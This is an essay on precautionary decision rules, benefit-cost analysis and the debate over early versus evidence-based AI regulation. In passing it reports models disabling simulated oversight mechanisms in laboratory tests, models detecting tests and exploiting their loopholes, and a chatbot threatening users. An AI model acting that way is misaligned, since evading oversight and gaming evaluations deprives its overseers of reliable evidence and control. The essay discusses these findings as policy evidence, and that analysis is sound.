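Even defenders of maximin think it is sensible only in special circumstances. The political philosopher John Rawls used it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to work out what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what their place in it would be. He regarded maximin as a rule of thumb and thought the case for it strongest when three conditions hold to the highest degree: the people choosing have no reliable probabilities, the options they reject could lead to outcomes they could hardly accept, and they care very little for what they might gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees them.

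Gardiner turned this into a "core" precautionary principle for regulators, who should act to avoid the worst outcome when Rawls's conditions hold. Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic, so that nobody can invoke the principle against a danger they have made up. Gardiner thought climate change was a good case because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the large cost of stabilising emissions. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops might qualify too, and the philosopher Jon Elster had made a similar argument about nuclear power in 1983. Sunstein remarks that the examples of crops and nuclear power now look badly out of date, which is a reason to be less confident about identifying new cases.

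### Whether AI meets the conditions

AI comes close to meeting the condition about probabilities, at least for extinction, since published estimates range from about 0.1% to above 99%. Narayanan and Kapoor see the unreliability of these estimates as a reason not to restrict AI, but for Rawls and Gardiner it is part of the case for looking at the worst outcome. The condition fits smaller disasters less well. For instance, criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, so insurers can start to learn from experience.

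People could hardly accept extinction. But maximin also requires considering the worst outcome of the precaution. A world that gave up advanced AI could still suffer a nuclear war or an engineered plague, perhaps one that AI would have helped to stop. If both options could end in extinction, their worst outcomes are equally bad and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. It favours a restriction only if the restriction makes the worst outcome less bad, not if it only makes that outcome less likely.

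The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. In Jones's calculations, people might reasonably accept a large risk of extinction for AI that halved death rates, so they would care about the gains they gave up. Whether the condition is met also depends on who is choosing. A healthy person with a good income may be content to wait for new medicines, but a person with a fatal illness may not. Sunstein similarly argues that strict regulation of genetically modified food could deprive people in extreme poverty of a cheap source of nutrition.

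Gardiner's argument about climate change relies on a softer version of this condition, in which the sacrifice may be large as long as it is manageable and small compared with the possible loss. Almost any sacrifice is small compared with extinction, so precautions against AI easily meet this version. But so would nearly every measure against nearly every threat to humanity, which means the condition would rule out very little. The condition is more useful for judging particular measures. Requiring developers to check whether a new model helps people make biological weapons sacrifices little of value, while an indefinite ban on advanced AI sacrifices a great deal, and only someone who expects little good from the technology could defend such a ban on Gardiner's terms.

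The remaining requirement is that the threat be realistic. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, objects that regulators can't apply this requirement without numbers. They might tolerate a 0.01% risk of an accident at a nuclear power plant but not a 0.001% risk that a new pathogen escapes from a laboratory. And if they have the numbers, they may as well use them to compare costs and benefits. The objection goes too far, because judging that a danger is more than trivial takes less knowledge than estimating its probability. Laboratory tests in which models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism give some reason to take loss of control seriously, though nobody can derive a probability from them.

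### Four objections to maximin

Sunstein considers four objections, beginning with the weakest, which is that the argument for maximin is trivial. If people can remove an unknown risk of catastrophe for $1, of course they should pay it. Sunstein largely accepts this. Policy disagreements nearly always arise because the precaution is burdensome. In a pandemic, for example, a government following maximin might order everyone to stay at home day after day. Following the rule when the burden is that large would mean dropping Rawls's condition about gains, and Sunstein finds the case for doing that far from obvious.

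Another objection, from economists who criticised Rawls, is that maximin makes sense only for people with infinite risk aversion. If one option offers a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a tiny chance of something terrible, and the other is certain to turn out either very bad or nearly terrible, maximin selects the second, which seems absurd. Phillips-Robins gives a more realistic example, in which a regulator must reject a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives because there is a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term danger. Sunstein replies that the objection assumes probabilities that are missing under Knightian uncertainty. Without them, nobody could know that great wealth was so likely or that the drug was so unlikely to do harm. Sunstein therefore rejects the objection under pure uncertainty but accepts that it can hold when people know that a probability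 lies within a low range, such as 0.02% to 0.05%.

The third objection is that Knightian uncertainty doesn't exist. The economist Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal one. On this view, commuters who say they can't put a number on a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but still take the train, must think an attack very unlikely. Sunstein agrees that choices reveal beliefs but denies that this makes the beliefs well founded. An observer could also infer probabilities from the decisions his two Labradors make about cars and strangers. And a person can bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn without having any idea how many balls of each colour it contains.

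Phillips-Robins sides with Friedman, arguing that an official has to choose some policy on AI, even if it is to do nothing, and that every choice is in effect a bet. Phillips-Robins also cites the Dutch book argument, which is meant to show that people who ignore the rules of probability can be made to lose money. Suppose someone pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. They have spent $1.20 and will get back $1 whatever the weather. To avoid this, the prices they are willing to pay must add up to $1, just as the probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 100%. But Sunstein has the better of this exchange, because the Dutch book argument establishes only that a person's numbers should be consistent. Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 60% can both avoid that loss, so the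 argument doesn't help a government choose between them.

The objection Sunstein takes most seriously is that pure uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually put some bounds on the probability of a harm, perhaps between 1% and 5%. Sunstein concedes this but replies that the exceptions matter because "we are living with some of them". It is hard to say whether AI is one of the exceptions. Sunstein asks whether the probability of horrific harm from AI in the next fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no basis for an answer. Someone could doubt all four numbers and still be confident that the probability is above one in a million, which is enough for many decisions.

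### How precaution can do harm

Sunstein warns that removing one worst case may destroy large benefits or create new dangers that can be as uncertain as the old one. The replacement of refrigerator coolants that damaged the ozone layer is a small example. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, a Lancaster University working paper, Kaivanto (2025) recounts that some of the substitutes proved toxic to laboratory animals. They could also cost many times as much as the original coolants, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries, and they added to global warming. These harms do not mean that governments were wrong to protect the ozone layer.

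Phillips-Robins thinks the precautionary principle can paralyse anyone who tries to follow it when action and inaction both risk catastrophe. Research on new pathogens might prevent the next pandemic or start it. AI might cure the worst diseases or destroy humanity. A person told only to avoid catastrophe can't tell whether to pursue such research or ban it.

There may also be too many catastrophes to guard against. Sunstein imagines a society facing 10, 20 or even 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with as many lesser hazards, some of them 90% likely. If it spends all it can on preventing one catastrophe, it may have nothing left for the hazards most likely to occur. It could end up poor and still exposed to the other catastrophes.

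For these reasons Sunstein asks how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. People can often answer both questions roughly without knowing the probabilities. Sunstein does not conclude that they should always or never follow maximin. In the hardest cases they have to use their judgement, and Sunstein thinks it is reasonable to take strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe when waiting would be imprudent.

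### One choice under three rules

In Sunstein's example, people choose between two options without knowing the probabilities of the outcomes, which are scored by how good or bad they are. The first option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst outcome of −5. The second has a best outcome of 15 and a worst outcome of −6. Under maximin, people choose the first option because its worst outcome is less bad. They give up the chance of gaining 5 more points to avoid the risk of losing 1 more.

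Minimax regret is a rule for people who want to avoid a serious mistake. They choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between what they get and the most they could have got in the same circumstances. Suppose two options both turn out well in a good state of the world and badly in a bad one. In the good state, the first option yields 10 and the second yields 15, so choosing the first brings a regret of 5. In the bad state, the first option is better by 1, so choosing the second brings a regret of 1. The largest possible regret is 5 for the first option and 1 for the second, so the rule favors the second.

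The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, is a compromise between optimism and pessimism. People give the worst outcome a weight *w*, between 0 and 1, and the best outcome the rest of the weight. The options then score

first: 10(1 − *w*) − 5*w* = 10 − 15*w*

second: 15(1 − *w*) − 6*w* = 15 − 21*w*

The first option scores higher only if *w*, the weight on the worst case, is greater than 5/6. A complete pessimist sets the weight at 1 and so follows maximin, while a complete optimist sets it at 0 and follows maximax, the rule of choosing the option with the best possible outcome. The weight expresses an attitude, so evidence can't show that it is correct.

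Another rule, the principle of insufficient reason, is to treat every outcome as equally likely when there is no reason to think otherwise. The first option is then worth 2.5 on average and the second 4.5. Sunstein rejects this rule as essentially arbitrary. The result depends on how people divide up the future. If they list "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", each gets a probability of 50%. If they split "no catastrophe" into "great benefits" and "modest benefits", the probability of catastrophe drops to a third without any new evidence.

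As Sunstein points out, the right choice depends on what the numbers stand for. If the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, maximin looks much more attractive. Changing the −6 to −600 makes the other rules agree with maximin. The largest regret from the second option becomes 595, so minimax regret now favours the first, and under the Hurwicz rule the worst case needs only 1/120 of the weight to favour it too.

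In Sunstein's example, a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cause a net loss of $10 million. A government following maximin must ban it. Under minimax regret, the government would allow it, and under the Hurwicz rule, it would impose a ban only if it gave the worst case more than 99.5% of the weight. A country that can easily afford to lose $10 million has little reason to follow maximin in this case.

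Some philosophers think that precaution also conflicts with logic. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extends a proof by the philosopher Martin Peterson about one version of the precautionary principle. This version forbids people to choose the option more likely to end in catastrophe, and permits either option if the two are equally likely to do so. Suppose two AI policies carry the same chance of catastrophe, but one is more likely to lead to a cure for cancer. Anyone who thinks good outcomes should be as likely as possible must choose that policy, while this version of the principle permits either. Stewart shows that the conflict remains even when people can't compare the likelihood or the value of every outcome. Stewart acknowledges that a defender of precaution can escape this proof by letting other considerations break the tie, but also proves a similar result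 for a version without the clause about ties.

### When a range of estimates is enough

If people know the range of possible outcomes, they may not need any of these rules. Sunstein recommends break-even analysis, which means checking whether a measure would be worthwhile at both ends of the range. Suppose a cybersecurity regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. The government should go ahead, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. Similarly, it would be a mistake to ban a new technology, such as some use of AI, that would cost society $500 million and bring benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion.

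The method fails when the range includes the break-even point. Sunstein imagines a technology whose costs could range from nothing to $900 billion, or even human extinction, and whose benefits could range from nothing to $900 billion or more. Checking the ends of those ranges will not produce an answer.

Both situations occur in AI policy. In the earlier example, a safety programme costing $100 billion had to lower the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 80,000 to be worthwhile, and a halt costing $10 trillion had to lower it by at least 1 in 800. Suppose experts agreed only that each measure would lower the risk by somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The programme would be worthwhile anywhere in that range. The halt would be worthwhile only in the upper part of it, so people would have to narrow the range or fall back on a rule such as maximin.

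### The case for counting costs and benefits

Phillips-Robins wants governments to estimate probabilities and use benefit-cost analysis, the method behind the break-even condition, even for extreme risks. If probabilities are inevitable, as Friedman thought, the way to deal with bad estimates is to make better ones. People who rely on intuition instead have the same biases and are less likely to notice them. Phillips-Robins also argues that maximin is useless for everyday policy, because no measure can rule out a pandemic altogether and officials still have to decide how much to spend on vaccines. American agencies already use benefit-cost analysis, and trying to change their habits would probably be futile.

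US federal agencies follow Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on analysing regulations. In a 2022 essay, Phillips-Robins proposed adding a section on catastrophic and existential risks. Phillips-Robins also proposed a presidential order that would make agencies report every year on the risks in their field, with experts' estimates of the probabilities. At the time, no agency had published a calculation of the value of preventing a disaster caused by hostile or misaligned AI.

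The essay acknowledges that the arithmetic can break down when dangers have fat tails, as many do. This means that extreme events are much more common than a bell curve would predict. Between 1871 and 2021, the largest monthly rise in American share prices was 50.3%, compared with about 16% if price changes had followed a bell curve. An analyst who assumes the wrong curve can therefore miss most of the danger. The economist Martin Weitzman showed how much this matters for climate change. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a doubling of carbon dioxide warms the planet by more than five degrees. On a bell curve, warming of more than about six degrees is very unlikely, but with a fat tail, the chance of more than ten degrees is above 1%. On some assumptions, the expected loss becomes infinite, which would imply that society should spend nearly everything it has on prevention.

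Analysts can avoid the infinity by limiting how bad they assume extinction would be, but then the result depends heavily on the limit they choose. Phillips-Robins therefore wants agencies to start with the numbers and also explain in words why a measure makes sense. This is especially important when a tiny probability of an enormous benefit dominates the sum. An official may reasonably believe an estimate that a programme will save ten lives. If the estimate is billions of lives, the calculation is more likely to be wrong, so the official should rely less on it and more on what similar programmes have achieved.

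The budget office revised Circular A-4 in November 2023, but in January 2025 the president ordered it to revoke the new version and restore the one from 2003 (Federal Register, 2025). The office did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, less than a year after agencies had begun applying the new guidance to proposed rules. The same order requires agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one. A rule on AI safety could therefore pass a benefit-cost test and still face an obstacle unrelated to its merits, unless it fell under an exemption such as the one for national security.

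Agencies still have to weigh costs and benefits. In *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, Speck (2026) quotes two tax specialists, Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant, who complain that the required analysis ignores how a rule distributes money between people. The complaint also applies to AI, because an analysis that adds all costs and benefits together can't show whether the people who would profit are the same people who would bear the risk.

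### Setting the standard of proof by the cost of mistakes

Kaivanto approaches the problem through the two mistakes a regulator can make, stopping a harmless product and allowing a harmful one. The method comes from signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists use to decide, for example, when a faint blip on a radar screen should count as an aircraft. The regulator looks at the evidence and asks how many times likelier it would be if the product were harmful than if it were harmless. If this ratio is above a threshold, the regulator stops the product. The best threshold is

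(probability harmless ÷ probability harmful) × (cost of wrongly stopping ÷ cost of wrongly allowing),

where each cost is the extra loss compared with making the right decision. Suppose a product has a 90% chance of being harmless, wrongly stopping it would cost $1 billion, and wrongly allowing it would cost $90 billion. The threshold is 9 × 1/90, or 0.1. The regulator should then stop the product unless the evidence is at least ten times likelier for a harmless product than for a harmful one.

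In many fields, scientists accept a finding only if chance alone would produce such a strong result less than 5% of the time, and they use the same threshold whether the question concerns a shampoo or a nuclear reactor. Kaivanto sees the weak precautionary principle as a patch for the mismatch between this habit and the needs of government.

The model has three possible results, which Kaivanto compares to traffic lights. If wrongly allowing a product has a far higher expected cost than wrongly stopping it, the light is red and the regulator should act without waiting for another study. If wrongly stopping it has the far higher expected cost, the light is green. In between, the light is amber, and the regulator should wait and monitor. The better the available science, the wider the amber zone, because a good study is worth waiting for. Kaivanto illustrates this with a particular tolerance.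 If studies are so poor that their results for harmful and harmless products differ on average by only a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely results scatter), the light turns red once the expected cost of wrongly stopping the product falls below about 57% of the expected cost of wrongly allowing it. If the results differ by two standard deviations, that threshold drops to about 1 part in 1,500.

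When people think the science is worthless, the amber zone disappears. They will want either to shut the industry down or to remove every restriction, depending on whether they fear the harm or the lost benefits more. Kaivanto suggests that mistrust of science could divide the public over AI in this way.

The model still needs probabilities, since its formula begins with the chance that the product is harmful. It also requires someone to list the losses from each mistake. That may be possible for an AI system that reads medical scans, which a regulator can try out for a limited time in a few hospitals. Kaivanto concludes that it is not possible for the general-purpose models behind chatbots, because nobody can list everything people might do with them. The method therefore fails for the systems that cause most of the concern about catastrophe.

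### What the rules recommend for AI

To compare the rules in a simplified example, suppose safe AI would bring benefits worth $1,000 trillion and a catastrophe would cost $8,000 trillion, the value placed earlier on 8 billion lives. A government can take no precaution, pay $100 billion for tests that may detect a dangerous system before its release, or halt AI development permanently. The table shows the results in trillions of dollars, assuming the halt works.

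| | AI is safe | AI is dangerous and tests detect it | AI is dangerous and tests miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | 1,000 | −8,000 | −8,000 |
| Testing | 999.9 | −0.1 | −8,000.1 |
| Permanent halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under maximin, the government halts AI and would do so even if the benefits were a thousand times greater. Minimax regret also leads to the halt, but only because the catastrophe is worse than losing the benefits. Under the Hurwicz rule, the government halts AI if it gives the worst case more than 1/9 of the weight. Gardiner's principle supports the halt only if people care little about $1,000 trillion.

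All three rules rank testing below doing nothing. Tests that occasionally fail still allow the worst outcome and add their own cost to it. This would be true even if they caught 99 dangerous systems out of 100, because the rules depend only on the extreme outcomes, not on how likely they are. If the tests never failed, minimax regret would favour testing, and so would the Hurwicz rule for almost any weight. Under maximin, the government would still prefer the halt, giving up $1,000 trillion to save the $100 billion that the tests cost. Real safeguards lower risks without eliminating them, so these rules are poor guides to most measures governments are likely to consider.

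The recommendation to halt AI also depends on the halt preventing the catastrophe. If another country would build the same dangerous system anyway, a government that halts its own research gives up the benefits and still suffers the catastrophe. Maximin then gives no reason to prefer the halt to doing nothing, and the other two rules favour doing nothing.

Benefit-cost analysis does count partial protection as a benefit. If the tests catch half of all dangerous systems, they are worth paying for as long as the chance that AI is dangerous is above 1 in 40,000. Nearly every forecaster who has published an estimate would accept that the chance is that high. The permanent halt is a better choice than these tests only if the chance is above 20%, which was the estimate of the concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's group of 22. If the tests catch nine dangerous systems out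 of ten, the chance has to be above about 56% for the halt to be better. The choice between testing and a halt therefore depends as much on how often the tests fail as on how likely AI is to be dangerous.

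## Acting early or waiting for evidence

In the comparison between testing and a halt, a government decides once, using what it knows at the time. A government can also spend a year learning more about AI before it decides. Many critics of precaution prefer this. Most of them accept that AI will need some rules, but they think lawmakers will get them wrong if they write them now.

### Why early rules might do harm

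The strongest form of the objection to acting early combines three worries. Lawmakers who act early know little about the technology, so they may aim at the wrong danger. Their rules then become hard to remove because officials, lawyers and companies have organised their work around them. People also go without benefits the technology would have brought, such as new medicines, and hardly anyone complains because they don't know what they are missing.

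*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that the European Union has already misdirected its regulation by basing the AI Act on methods that suited an older kind of AI, such as a program that scores loan applicants. A regulator can say what such a program is for and check whether it does the job fairly. The Act therefore sorts applications by their likely risk and sets requirements for each class. This sorting is hard to do for the large language models behind chatbots because, as Kaivanto also argued, nobody can list everything people might do with them.

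A companion piece, AEI's *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), argues that before regulators can manage a harm, they must define it, detect it, and design a remedy that works reliably and costs less than the harm. With language models they fail at the first step, because even the developers do not know why a model produces a particular output. AEI therefore prefers rules for particular applications. This is a good argument against long lists of requirements, but AEI's alternative has the same weakness. If nobody can list the harms a general-purpose model might do, rules for particular applications will miss the unlisted ones too. AEI also accepts that officials facing a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability should compare the worst case of releasing a technology with the worst case of withholding it, and should step in once "waiting and learning" is no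 longer prudent, though when that happens remains in dispute.

The legal scholar McGinnis (2010) had already made a similar argument about ignorance in *Accelerating AI*. McGinnis wanted "friendly" AI, which would not decide on its own to harm people, but thought the government knew too little to tell developers how to build it, or even to define it well enough to offer a prize for it. The paper instead suggested modest research grants, with panels of scientists choosing the projects, as in American medical research. Slowing AI down could also make people less safe, McGinnis argued, because advanced AI might warn of dangers from other technologies, such as biotechnology. McGinnis thought bans were unenforceable partly because people could do AI research in a garage, an argument that is weaker now that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres.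 The argument about ignorance has held up better, since governments still have no agreed test for whether a model is safe.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, puts more weight on the benefits lost through precaution. Its *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) recommends an "innovation principle", under which governments assume that a new technology is beneficial and write narrow rules for specific problems if they occur. Its main cautionary example is genetically modified crops, which several countries banned although scientists almost unanimously considered them safe. ITIF cites research suggesting that the crops could have saved thousands of people from dying of malnutrition in African countries that delayed approval. It also recalls a digital rights group's warning in 2005 that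 radio chips would turn American passports into "terrorist beacons". The passports now contain the chips, and terrorists have not used them to find Americans.

The policies ITIF criticizes include bans on delivery robots and self-driving cars. A city that regulates delivery robots too loosely can tighten its rules after a few minor injuries. But ITIF thinks precaution makes sense for technologies such as nuclear power, where a mistake could be catastrophic. So its argument applies to advanced AI only if AI could not cause a catastrophe. In 2019 ITIF dismissed the possibility of catastrophe by quoting a robotics executive, who thought a scientist was as likely to build a murderous AI as to build the space station from Lego by accident. That comparison is harder to defend now that models have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms in laboratory tests.

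The worry about entrenchment is harder to answer. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that by making rules prematurely we could "lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic" and so bring about the world the rules' supporters fear. *Radical Optionality*, an essay by Winter and Bullock (2026), gives a small historical example. In 1992 the US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home copying of music on digital recorders, but the personal computer made most of the Act obsolete almost at once. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*, argues more broadly that lawmakers' urge to legislate on new technology is usually stronger than the justification for doing so.

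However, some rules are much easier to undo than others. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it fifteen months later. Statutes and treaties are harder to undo, though legislators can give a statute an expiry date. An obsolete law about tape recorders also does little damage. The critics' case is strongest against permanent, expensive rules and fairly weak against a reporting requirement that lapses after three years.

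### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma in which governments that act early risk the lasting bad rules Ball fears, while harm may happen if they wait. Without that second risk, the critics would easily win the argument.

Every regulator faces some version of this, but AI changes unusually fast. In January 2025, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person up to ten minutes. A year later, the figure was about half an hour. By the time researchers finish a careful study of today's models, most people may be using different ones. Toxicologists rarely have this problem, because a solvent's chemistry doesn't change during a ten-year study.

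Testing models before release can produce evidence before anyone gets hurt, but Bengio and colleagues report that reliable tests have become harder to conduct. Models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and they exploit loopholes in the tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass and still be dangerous, so passing is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

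Nobody knows how much time there is to gather evidence. Bengio and colleagues think that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI speeds up AI research. A government that waits loses little if progress stalls, but if progress accelerates, a dangerous system may be built before research on its risks is finished.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

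Economists value delay using an idea borrowed from finance called option value, which is the value of being able to decide later, with better information. Suppose a builder is unsure whether a town will grow. For $10,000, the builder can buy the right to purchase a field at today's price at any time in the next two years. If the town grows, the builder buys the field, and if it doesn't, the builder loses only the $10,000.

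An article in The Dispatch, an American political magazine, uses this idea to defend waiting. It argues that a government can wait to see where a new technology causes problems and still choose any rule it likes, and that rushing to keep up may produce the wrong rules.

Sunstein had used the same theory to argue for precaution in "Irreversible and Catastrophic", a 2005 article mainly about global warming. The article proposed an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, under which regulators who do not know how likely or how large an irreversible harm is should be willing to pay for the option of preventing it later. The standard example is an ancient forest. An owner who leaves it standing this year can still cut it down next year, but it will not grow back once it is cut, so it is worth giving up some timber income while people find out what lives there.

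Releasing an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, is like cutting down the forest because the developer can't recall the copies if someone later discovers that the model helps people make weapons. A developer who spends three more months on tests can still release the model afterwards, but people go without whatever good it would have done in that time.

Sunstein acknowledged that acting early can cause irreversible losses, just as waiting can. A company can't recover the money it spent complying with a mistaken rule, and people can die waiting for a delayed medicine. It is therefore more useful to ask how much each choice would rule out, and for how long, than whether its effects are irreversible. A bad law might do damage for twenty years before a legislature repeals it, but human extinction would be permanent. Most AI harms are less final than extinction,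 and for those the comparison can favor either acting early or waiting.

A small calculation shows what the decision depends on. Suppose a precaution costs 10, in billions of dollars, and would prevent a loss of 1,000, but there is only a 5% chance that the danger is real. A government that acts now pays 10 whatever the truth is. If it waits a year instead, it finds out for certain. If the danger is imaginary, it has spent nothing. If the danger is real, it takes the precaution then and pays 10, unless it is already too late, in which case it loses 1,000. Let *q* be the chance that it is too late. The expected cost of waiting is

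0.05 × [10(1 − *q*) + 1,000*q*] = 0.5 + 49.5*q*.

Waiting costs less than 10 on average only if *q*, the chance of being too late, is below about 19%. If *q* is 5%, waiting costs about 3 on average, so the government should wait. If *q* is 30%, waiting costs about 15, so it should act now.

The precaution easily passes the break-even test, since it costs 10 and prevents an expected loss of 50. Waiting can still be better, because the test compares acting now with never acting, rather than with acting later. The critics are right about this, and supporters of precaution often overlook it.

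Now suppose that the government can repeal the precaution after a year, and that only 2 of its cost of 10 falls in the first year. Acting now costs 2, plus another 8 if the danger turns out to be real, for an average of 2 + 0.05 × 8 = 2.4. Waiting is then better only if *q* is below about 4%. A government should therefore be much more willing to adopt a rule it can easily repeal. People who worry that laws are hard to undo have a reason to wait, but an equally good reason to ask for laws that expire.

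### The debate over evidence-based AI policy

In this example, the truth becomes known automatically after a year. In practice, somebody has to find it, and much of the information belongs to the companies that a new rule would affect.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, respond to demands that AI rules meet a high standard of evidence. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most expensive AI models, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress had urged the veto, saying there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted no new rules until people understood what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. Seventeen researchers took a more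 moderate position, asking for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policies and calling for more research and monitoring.

Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is a biased sample. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so outside researchers could not learn from it. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Researchers can quickly count how often a model insults an ethnic group, but detecting subtler prejudice in how it describes people takes far more work. Most computer science professors have also received money from large technology companies or worked for them at some time.

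Casper and colleagues also compare today's demands for evidence with earlier ones. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Casper and colleagues print these passages beside the letter about the California bill, with the subjects blanked out, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who helped run the company's campaign of delay and later changed sides. Green called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

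The guessing game proves less than it seems to. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doctor was asking Congress to overlook strong evidence, whereas the evidence for an AI catastrophe is thin. People who wanted proof of harm before anyone banned genetically modified crops used much the same words, and they were right. The tobacco and fossil-fuel precedents are a good reason to check who is asking for more evidence and who pays them. Casper and colleagues do this, and report that five of the seventeen researchers had company ties that their article did not disclose, though such ties don't show that the researchers are wrong.

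Their better argument depends on the difference between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Not knowing enough about a risk can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a poor reason to postpone a reporting requirement, because reporting is a way to learn more about the risk.

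They propose 15 goals of this sort. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks. Developers would have to register their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, and describe what each is for. They would assess the risks, have outsiders assess them too, and explain how they plan to reduce them. They would also document their security, their computing power, their procedures for shutting a model down and how people use it after release, and they would report serious incidents. The authorities would see all these documents, and the public would see edited versions. The remaining goals are to label AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers, and let courts compare an accused developer's documents with those of its competitors.

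Requiring risk assessments by law matters because companies otherwise have a reason to avoid putting risks in writing. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide warning businesses that if an engineer describes a possible design fault in an email, an opposing lawyer may show it to a jury. If every developer must produce an assessment, a company can no longer protect itself by leaving risks unrecorded.

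The table shows how many of the 15 goals each jurisdiction had reached by February 2025, according to Casper and colleagues.

| | Met | Partly met | Only proposed, in full or in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 |

No jurisdiction had given courts the power to compare documents. The row for the United States is out of date at state level, because California and New York have since passed laws requiring frontier developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risks.

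Developers might object that 15 sets of paperwork are a burden. Casper and colleagues answer that the leading companies have already promised to do the most demanding parts, such as risk assessments. This answer is weaker for small companies that have promised nothing, although thresholds based on cost or computing power would exempt most small companies. Others fear that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the reports persuaded legislators, which is how evidence should influence policy. AEI makes the more serious objection that developers can document only the harms they can anticipate. This weakens the case for risk assessments much more than the case for incident reports and monitoring after release, which can reveal unexpected harms.

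Winter and Bullock recommend a similar policy, although they are much more sympathetic to the critics of precaution. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare in case they need it later, by hiring experts, arranging secure ways to test models and share information, and drafting flexible legal powers. These preparations take years, so a government that begins only when the danger is unmistakable will probably act too late or regulate hastily and badly.

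American politics in 2026 offers some support for this. The Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026) complains that some officials wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug", requiring approval before release, only a couple of months after the Trump administration had proposed a light-touch framework. The commentator blames panic. If that is right, even people who dislike regulation should want a well-prepared government, because a frightened and ignorant one may choose the harshest measure available.

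Winter and Bullock go too far when they say governments should spend almost unlimited money on preparation. They argue that AI may be so important that a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the expense a thousand times over. But whether the expense is justified depends on how large the benefit is. A new office that improves the outcome by a trillionth is a waste of money even if AI turns out to matter more than the industrial revolution.

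### What a trial with 153 novices could settle

Biological weapons are one of the few catastrophic risks on which researchers have run a large experiment. By early 2025 AI systems were outscoring biologists in written tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, mentions in *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But knowing the steps of a procedure doesn't guarantee being able to carry it out, and nobody knew whether a beginner with a chatbot could do the work in a laboratory.

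Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, the participants had eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together model reverse genetics, the technique of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One randomly chosen group could use only the internet. The other could also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had received four hours of training in how to use the models.

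Of the roughly 76 people in each group, four completed the core tasks in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about three times out of four. The trial therefore provided no evidence that the models of mid-2025 could turn beginners into competent virologists, although some people had inferred from the written tests that they could.

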